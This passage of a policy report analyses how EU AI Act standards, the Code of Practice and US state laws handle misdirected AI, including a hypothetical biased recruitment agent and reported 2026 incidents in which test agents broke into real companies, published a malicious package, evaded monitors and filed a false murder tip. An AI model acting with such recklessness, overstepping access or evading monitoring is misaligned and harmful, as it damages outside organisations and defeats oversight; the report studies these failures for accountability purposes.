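| Logging | 12 | Records that help to trace the failure |
| Transparency | 13 | Known circumstances that reduce accuracy |
| Human oversight | 14 | Staff who can notice "unexpected performance" and stop the system |
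| Accuracy | 15 | Ability to perform the intended task |
| Robustness | 15 | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Only if an unauthorised outsider caused it |
| Quality management | 17 | Procedures for testing, monitoring and reporting |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Checks that the provider has met the other requirements |

Robustness and cybersecurity roughly match the engineer's question about faults and the security specialist's question about attackers. Accuracy is more promising, because the European Commission defines it as a system's ability to perform the task for which it "has been designed", and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. By that definition, the gas company's agent became inaccurate when the leaks moved.

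However, the provider chooses how to measure accuracy. The standards must require providers to select, declare and validate suitable metrics, but the request doesn't require test data that separate the intended goal from its proxies. A provider could therefore report the share of correct answers on questions like those used in training.

Article 10 comes closer to the missing step. It requires providers to address their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of a sepsis model would have had to consider whether a doctor's order represents illness or only suspicion of it. This is nearly a duty to list proxies, but a developer could record its assumption without asking what else the model might have learned from the same data.

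Article 9 is the broadest requirement. It covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks regardless of cause, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices, and requires tests that show the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider must set the metrics and thresholds before testing, which prevents it from changing a threshold after a bad result. The provider could still choose a metric that a misdirected system can satisfy.

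The legislators evidently had something like this failure in mind. The final text of the 2026 amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026) lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, separately from poor robustness, poor accuracy and attacks. The phrase is in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty of its own. It also covers only part of the problem, because an agent that still runs to the right after somebody has moved the coin is behaving predictably.

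So a wrong goal in a high-risk system has an owner on paper, but the gas company's agent might not count as high-risk. The Act covers AI safety components in the gas supply, and the amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation. The company could say that its agent only plans routes. A regulator could answer that finding leaks protects people, or could rely on another part of the definition, which covers components whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people, though the company would then presumably argue that the agent had not malfunctioned.

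### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) describes the committee's scope as AI and the related use of data, with no exclusions. The committee also considers international documents for adoption, but the Commission doesn't want harmonised standards based on them unless they fit the Act's purpose and approach.

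JTC 21 has five working groups. One advises on strategy, and the others handle operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity, which concerns attackers, is the only property with its own joint group. JTC 21 shares that group with JTC 13, the CEN and CENELEC committee for cybersecurity and data protection, and the group also works with ETSI and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

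That arrangement makes sense for cybersecurity, because JTC 13 has the expertise and another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers many of the same products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act. But a provider worried that its system might pursue the wrong goals has to combine the standards on risk, data and accuracy itself. The Commission tells the drafters to reflect the connections between requirements. JTC 21 also plans an overview of how its standards relate to each other, but the overview will contain no guidance or requirements, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

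ETSI has published its own standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and covers the whole life of a system, from design to disposal. An operator that followed it would protect its training data against tampering and watch for changes in the system's behaviour that could affect security, but the system could still be misdirected.

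EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission's request went only to CEN and CENELEC, which must take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, especially on cybersecurity and testing. If JTC 21 borrowed ETSI's methods for testing models without widening their purpose, it would mostly get tests for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

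Outsiders can't easily find out whether any working group has discussed learned goals. The European Ombudsman has examined a complaint that the agendas and minutes of JTC 21 and its groups are not public. The Ombudsman considers this a significant issue because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

### Late standards and new deadlines

The standards for the AI Act are late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, and by September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The text of the June 2025 request sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation circulated by the Council of the European Union, gives August 2026, which is more plausible.

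| Standard | Subject | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May |
| prEN 18229 series | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development in July |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development in July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July |
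| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias and datasets | In development in July |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July |

The quality management standard EN 18286 is the first standard published in support of the Act and applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its citation to 14 October 2026. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 governs how a company organises its work, not what its models learn.

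The more relevant draft here is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which borrows some terms from ISO 14971 and, like that standard, starts from possible harm. Providers would have to identify hazards, estimate the risks, test the system and keep collecting information after sale. They would also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, because the draft specifies no acceptable levels. An annex gives examples of hazards, but it is not binding, so even an entry on wrongly learned goals would not oblige anyone to test for them.

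Robustness is harder to trace. None of the main JTC 21 standards that Portail Qualité listed in July has "robustness" in its title. The list covers only some of the 35 standards the committee had in development, so this doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up their work, including setting up a small drafting group for six delayed standards. They also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a draft if national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. JTC 21 then deals with comments from that stage in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a national body approved the risk-management draft but pointed out that it has no test for proxies, companies could be using the standard for years before an edition with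 that test appeared.

Legislators responded to the delays by postponing the deadlines. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk requirements, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The finding for high-risk systems is therefore "assigned without a requirement or test" for now. A general requirement will apply from the new dates, but whether there will be a test for wrong goals still depends on the drafters.

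### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest, in Article 55, cover models with "systemic risk", which comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

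Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for these models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

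The Code's list of possible sources of loss of control includes misalignment with human intent, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. None of these requires an attacker or a malfunction. Signatories must consider a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities, so the Code covers both whether an agent can reach the coin and whether it tries to.

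Before releasing a model, a signatory must define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. It must then evaluate the model using methods that are at least state of the art, and normally have independent outside evaluators assess it too. It may not release the model if the risk is unacceptable. The signatory sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must also describe how it intends the model to behave. Assessors need this description to recognise when a model has the wrong goal. For its most capable models, the signatory must generally update the report at least every six months.

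Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company's control, so the Code covers one of the more extreme ways of losing control of a model, even if no outsider is involved.

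The claim that a misdirected system has no owner doesn't hold for the most capable models, because the AI Office has the mandate and developers must test and report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 55 binds them even if they don't sign the voluntary Code. The Council of the European Union notes that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can still rely on the Code to show how it complies, while other developers must show that their own methods are adequate.

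Most of the leading Western developers had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Amazon and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. The Act still covers models from these three companies if they are powerful enough and offered in the EU, but the AI Office has less of an agreed basis for judging the companies' tests.

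The strongest objection to relying on the Code is that developers choose most of the tests themselves. The Code requires them to look for misalignment, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or prescribe test situations in which the intended goal conflicts with a proxy for it. This is partly sensible, since a fixed test would soon be out of date and developers could train models to pass it. But it means the AI Office has to recognise weak evaluations. The legislators thought it necessary to write into the amending law that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

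Standards could eventually make the tests more uniform. Article 40 also provides for standardisation requests on general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but the 2025 request covers only high-risk systems.

The Code also leaves out smaller models and failures whose effects stay local. The CoinRun agent, the energy controller and the gas-dispatch agent would all be far below the computing threshold. A large model can also acquire a wrong goal after its developer has finished testing it.

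### A recruitment agent that rejects career breaks

Suppose a signatory releases a large model after careful evaluation. A software vendor uses the model to build a recruitment agent that reads applications and proposes a shortlist, and checks that the agent treats career breaks neutrally. A supermarket chain then buys the agent and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 20,000 past applications to the chain, with accurate notes on which applicants turned out to be suitable.

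The chain used to recruit mainly from its competitors, so only 1% of the suitable applicants had been out of work for more than a year. Long breaks were common among unsuitable applicants, so the agent learns to prefer people with unbroken careers. Later the chain starts a scheme for people returning to work, and breaks become common among suitable applicants too. The agent still writes sensible summaries and arranges interviews efficiently, but it rejects everyone with a long break, most of whom are women who have been raising children.

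| Suitable applicants | Past records | Return-to-work scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a long career break | 1% | 30% |
| Shortlisted, among those without a break | 94% | 94% |
| Shortlisted, among those with a break | 0% | 0% |
| Shortlisted overall | 93% | 66% |

The agent would score 93% in a test on past records, only one point below what it would score if it treated both groups equally. This is goal misgeneralization, because the notes in the training data were correct. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Providers of some listed systems can argue that theirs pose no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as this agent probably does.

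The model developer has the least to do with the failure. Under Article 53 it must give the vendor documentation about the model's capabilities and limits, and under Article 55 it had to assess systemic risks. The model had no such habit when the developer tested it, and one supermarket's shortlist is not a systemic risk. This might change if hundreds of customers found that small amounts of ordinary data gave the model harmful habits. That susceptibility would be a property of the model, and Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment gives developers good reason to test for it.

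The chain could in theory become the developer of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each application has 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), one pass through the data takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁷ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is roughly 800,000 times less than the threshold. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Emergent misalignment, for instance, can follow from training on a few thousand examples.

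Responsibility therefore rests with either the vendor or the chain, depending on how Article 25 applies. The chain starts as a "deployer", a company that uses a system under its own authority. It becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system and the system remains high-risk. In Osborne Clarke's text, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose.

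If the vendor planned for customers to fine-tune the agent and covered this in its original assessment, the change is not substantial, and the vendor stays responsible, even for a habit that came from data the vendor may never have seen. Article 26 makes the chain responsible for the quality of the input data it controls, but the Act defines input data as the data a system uses to produce an output. The applications used for fine-tuning are training data, which fall under Article 10 and are the vendor's responsibility.

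If the vendor had not planned for fine-tuning, the question of who is the provider becomes circular. The agent's purpose is still recruitment, so fine-tuning makes the chain the provider only if it has affected compliance. Finding this out requires testing the agent for harmful habits, which is the provider's duty. A chain that assumes it is still a deployer won't run the test that could show it has become the provider. The chain could also become the provider by putting its own name on the agent, which is easy to check.

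| Party | Risk management | Testing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Systemic risks (Article 55) | Model evaluations (Article 55 and the Code) | To the AI Office, if its model led to the harm (Article 55) |
| Vendor, while it is the provider | Foreseeable risks throughout the agent's life (Article 9) | Before sale (Article 9), with monitoring afterwards (Article 72) | To the national authority (Article 73) |
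| Chain, as deployer | Follow the instructions, provide human oversight and monitor use (Article 26) | No separate duty | To the vendor, then the authority (Article 26) |
| Chain, as provider | The vendor's duties pass to it (Articles 25 and 9) | New tests and a new conformity assessment (Articles 9 and 43) | To the national authority (Article 73) |

Even a new conformity assessment wouldn't necessarily involve an outside assessor, because Article 43 lets providers of recruitment systems do the assessment themselves. If the chain became the provider, the vendor would still have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such changes.

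The reporting rules fit this failure better than the rules on faults in earlier cases. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain harms, including a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so indirect sex discrimination could qualify even though the software worked. The provider normally has to report within 15 days of learning of the incident. But the chain's managers see plausible shortlists, and each rejected applicant sees only her own letter, so the provider may never learn of the discrimination and the 15 days may never start. The Commission consulted on draft guidance about these reports until 7 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but guidance on reporting can't help a company that hasn't noticed the discrimination.

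National authorities would supervise the agent, and the AI Office would supervise the model. The amendments extend the AI Office's exclusive responsibility to many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If the model's developer had also sold the recruitment agent, the AI Office could have examined both. The supermarket, as an outside deployer, would still answer to its national authority, which might be the first to hear of the rejected applicants. That authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office should tell it within four months whether it will.

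JTC 21 could close much of this gap by using its risk-management standard to require providers that allow fine-tuning to supply a set of tests and make customers run them before using the changed system. For the recruitment agent, one test would use pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year break. The vendor could prepare a few hundred pairs once and give them to every customer. The supermarket would have seen the pattern in an afternoon, without having to know whether it was legally a deployer or a provider.

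The chain has no such duties under the high-risk rules before December 2027, and may not have them then. Under the amended Act, a type of system lawfully on the market before that date need not meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly, and the chain could argue that fine-tuning does not change the design. EU equal-treatment law already applies to its hiring decisions, so a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can sue now.

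## AI agents that entered real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents caused trouble for outsiders while their developers were still testing them, whereas the supermarket's recruitment agent would have done its harm after it was sold. They broke into companies' computers, and one sent the police a false tip about a murder. At least two of the affected organisations didn't notice anything until a developer told them.

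### The incidents

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests and reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

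The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after identifying the company's system as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and the model got into a security company's database through one of them. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was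 real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, which the first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Other organisations had similar incidents. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, again after a configuration mistake in a test run by Irregular (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). The same week, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. One agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' websites during a security test. Google said the model stopped each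 time, but it disclosed the episode only after the Wall Street Journal contacted the company (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude models worked around access restrictions, ran commands on a server and submitted forms they should have left alone. One of these forms was a police tip submitted by Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions ruled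 out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms.

An Anthropic model also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, according to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them.

### A fault, a breach and a reckless model

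The safety engineer, security team and privacy officer who cleared the gas company's agent would each have found a problem in the Claude break-ins. The test environment had a fault, because it was connected to the internet when it shouldn't have been. The models breached the organisations' security, although no person had wanted to attack those organisations. Opus 4.7 also created a privacy problem by getting into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. An engineer applying SOTIF's ideas could add an insufficiency of specification, since nobody had told the models which systems were in scope.

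None of these findings explains why Opus 4.7 continued to act against a company it had identified as real. Anthropic first treated this question as secondary, and in its July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs a test). By September it had changed its mind and attributed the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment, which were recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue).

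The change was based on experiments with the incident records. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the history of the attack, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The July explanation, that Claude attacked because it sincerely believed the internet was a simulation, had therefore relied too much on the model's own account.

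Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a test, with a task that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

This behavior is better described as specification gaming, since the models pursued the flag in ways the designers didn't want. It is not goal misgeneralization, because Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking during training explains much of the difference between its models. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs.

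Isolation alone can't prevent such incidents when an agent's work is on the internet. The British institute had given its agents internet access on purpose, and Haiku 4.5 could not have done its job without the web. Some security specialists would still call all these incidents a containment problem. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that the fundamentals of cybersecurity decided the outcome in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, and Anthropic agrees that its four break-ins would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

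Much product regulation applies when a company sells something, but these models were being tested, often with their usual safeguards off. Developers could truthfully say that ordinary customers had not faced the same risk, but the organisations the models entered were not customers and had never agreed to take part in a test.

### Who noticed, and after how long

In each of the best-documented cases, the developer discovered the problem by reading its own records.

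| Case | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Who heard, and when | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | Affected parties, by 9 September | Six to eight months |
| Three other Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | Notices to the organisations on 27 July, one of them not yet reached by 30 July | Up to nearly four months |
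| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department, 8 October | More than four months for the first |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | 81 days |

Anthropic says it shared the last finding on 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date as 7 October, citing the police. Both may be right, since the company reportedly notified the department on the 7th and met with it the next day.

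The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police.

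That split matters for any law on reporting, because such laws usually set deadlines that run from discovery. The British institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that hour doesn't include the time the agents had already been active.

### Computer-crime law and breach notification

If an Anthropic employee had deliberately done what Mythos 5 did, it would have been a serious crime. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Anthropic intended its models to attack fictional targets, and a model is not a person whom a court can convict. Anthropic used the word "recklessness", and one part of the Act does cover reckless damage, but only if the access itself was intentional. Laws against false statements are similarly hard to apply to the murder tip and the visa applications,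 because they generally require that somebody knew the statement was false.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case against a developer that repeated the mistake after the summer of 2026, but knowing that a model might break into a system is still not the same as intending it to. The affected organisations could also sue for negligence if they knew whom to sue.

Breach-notification rules mostly require the organisation whose system or data was compromised to report the breach. This makes sense for an ordinary attack, since the attacker won't report it. It worked badly here because the developer had the evidence, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the intrusion.

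### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and regulates developers of frontier models, seemed the law most likely to apply. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, 2025). The most serious Claude case, in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package, matches none of the four kinds of incident the statute defines.

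| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Why the Mythos 5 case doesn't qualify |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, causing death or injury | The model entered other people's systems, and nobody touched its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The damage was far smaller |
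| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything or evade oversight |

The third row is the closest match. Anthropic had arguably lost control of a model that was breaking into strangers' computers for hours, but the statute counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's Hugging Face case also fell outside the law.

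Legislators deliberately narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 53 therefore comes close to excluding near misses in writing.

Legislators had a reason to choose a narrow definition, but they could have excluded simulated actions and kept real ones. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions while reasoning, correctly, that the setting was only simulated. That is 250 cases in every million episodes, and a state office that received them all would struggle to find the few that mattered. An office for catastrophic risk would, however, want to know about an agent that breaks into a real company, even if it hurts nobody, because the next agent may enter a hospital.

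SB 53 also imposes duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has invoked this duty against OpenAI, alleging that the company released models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Developers must also send the emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including unreleased ones. These summaries are confidential, however, and cover the developer's own assessments, which did not predict the break-ins.

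The incidents changed some positions in California. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower bill than the one Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

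### New York and Illinois in 2027

New York and Illinois have laws that take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* groups these with California's law as being based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws differ from California's in ways that would have affected these cases.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). If the false tip had counted as such an incident and the clock had started on 28 September, California's deadline would have been 13 October, which Anthropic would have met. New York's would have been 1 October, six days before the police heard anything. Neither deadline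 would have shortened the 72 days before discovery.

The Illinois law, SB 315, is more promising on that point. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask how soon the company reads the records of agents with internet access and whether anyone checks that a sealed test environment is really sealed. Either question could have exposed the weakness at Anthropic before it harmed an outsider. However, an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework would ask these questions only if the framework covered them.

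State reporting laws also don't ensure that the affected organisation learns of an incident, however short the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, reports go to an office in California, which may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. That list doesn't include a police department in Pennsylvania or a company whose database an agent has entered, and the public can't see the reports.

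### The White House and the two renamed institutes

The federal government responded on the day of Anthropic's October report. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group whose co-chairs include the head of the FTC, said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders told Curi and colleagues. The demand applies regardless of how much harm was done and requires companies to tell the affected organisations, so as written it covers everything that SB 53 leaves out.

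It is much weaker as a legal duty. The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. It also could not easily replace California's rules, because SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard instead only if that standard is in a designated law, regulation or guidance document, according to the text published by CounselStack. Unless the government writes the demand into such a document, the closest finding is "assigned without a requirement or test", since a company can't tell what would count as failing.

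Two government institutes had the technical knowledge to do more, and both had dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. When Britain renamed its institute in February, it also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's technical agenda narrowed less than its social one, and it kept working on models that misbehave without an attacker. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and its August 2026 announcement covered agents that had acted beyond their instructions in its own tests.

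In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to serve as industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Those examples did not mention misdirected agents, but the center's January 2026 request for public comment on securing AI agents included models that harm security without any adversarial input, by gaming their specification or pursuing misaligned objectives.

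The American institute counts misaligned objectives as a security matter when they threaten the security of a system. Mythos 5 entering a company's database clearly qualifies. The murder tip probably doesn't, because the police found no breach. The State Department case probably doesn't either, because the department said nobody had compromised its systems. In both cases, an agent submitted false information through a public form. The gas company's agent would also fall outside this definition. A request for comment also imposes no duties, although it could lead to a standard.

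### Disclosure by choice

Companies had no clear legal duty to disclose these incidents, so nearly everything the public knows about them came from companies that chose to publish it. Defenders of voluntary disclosure have a good deal of evidence. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three cases. It later published a less flattering diagnosis than its original one, along with the full record of the Mythos 5 incident. A company worried mainly about legal liability might have published far less. Anthropic also paused some of its training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

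Outside evaluators can check a company's own account. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR has access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that Anthropic then gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other groups, which let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays.

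These arrangements can reveal the kind of weakness behind the 72 days. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test in which two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs for its most capable models.

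Still, voluntary disclosure has been uneven. Google disclosed its incident after about four months, and only when a newspaper contacted it. Anthropic's first search missed a case. Outside testing also has risks, because the Meta incident and all four Claude break-ins happened in environments that Irregular had built. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the American institute, told reporters that Anthropic's October disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Stosz has an interest in that conclusion because he now works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, but the Google case supports it.

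The police complaint is a stronger criticism of Anthropic's monitoring than of its openness. Anthropic was slow to inform a police department about a false murder tip, taking nine days compared with three in July. But the larger failure was that nobody had read the record of an agent loose on the public internet. Reading the records may not be enough. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

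Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring works. This is a remedy, but Anthropic can reverse it at any time, and it doesn't bind Google or Meta. A rule could require any developer to review an agent's activity on real websites within a week and to tell the people affected within three days of finding a problem. Under such a rule, the Philadelphia police would have heard about the tip by 28 July.

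## What the cases share, where they differ, and which remedies worked

The seven cases differ most in who noticed the failure and in how soon anyone published a document about it.

| Case | Failure | Finding | Who noticed | Remedy | Years from first warning to first document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | A function that is unsafe though nothing has broken | Excluded in writing until 2019; a wrongly learned goal now has an owner but no test | The committee itself | A new standard from the same working group | 7 |
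| Medical devices | Deliberate attack | Assigned without a requirement or test until 2023 | Outside researchers and government auditors | Guidance, then a standard and a statute | 1 to draft guidance, 10 to the statute |
| Chatbots | Flattery that harms users | Divided with no lead body | The developer's staff, days after release | Lawsuits, state laws on nearby harms, the developer's own tests | None from a public body after 1.6 |
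| Mobile networks | A controller that meets its target by cutting callers off (hypothetical) | Excluded in writing by one group, assigned without a requirement to another | No group has raised it | A shared vocabulary and draft text on operator control | None on the failure itself |
| International AI committee | Models that learn wrong goals or game their scores | Assigned without a requirement or test | AI researchers | A joint group on functional safety, draft guidance on generative AI | None with a visible test after 5 |
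| EU AI Act | The same, in high-risk systems and the largest models | Assigned without a requirement or test for high-risk systems; owned for the largest models | Legislators and the experts who drafted the Code | A general risk duty and the Code of Practice | 4 |
| Test incidents of 2026 | Agents that entered real systems | Nearly excluded in writing in California; assigned without a requirement in Washington | The developers, from their own records | Voluntary disclosure and a White House demand | 0.2, to a demand with no penalty |

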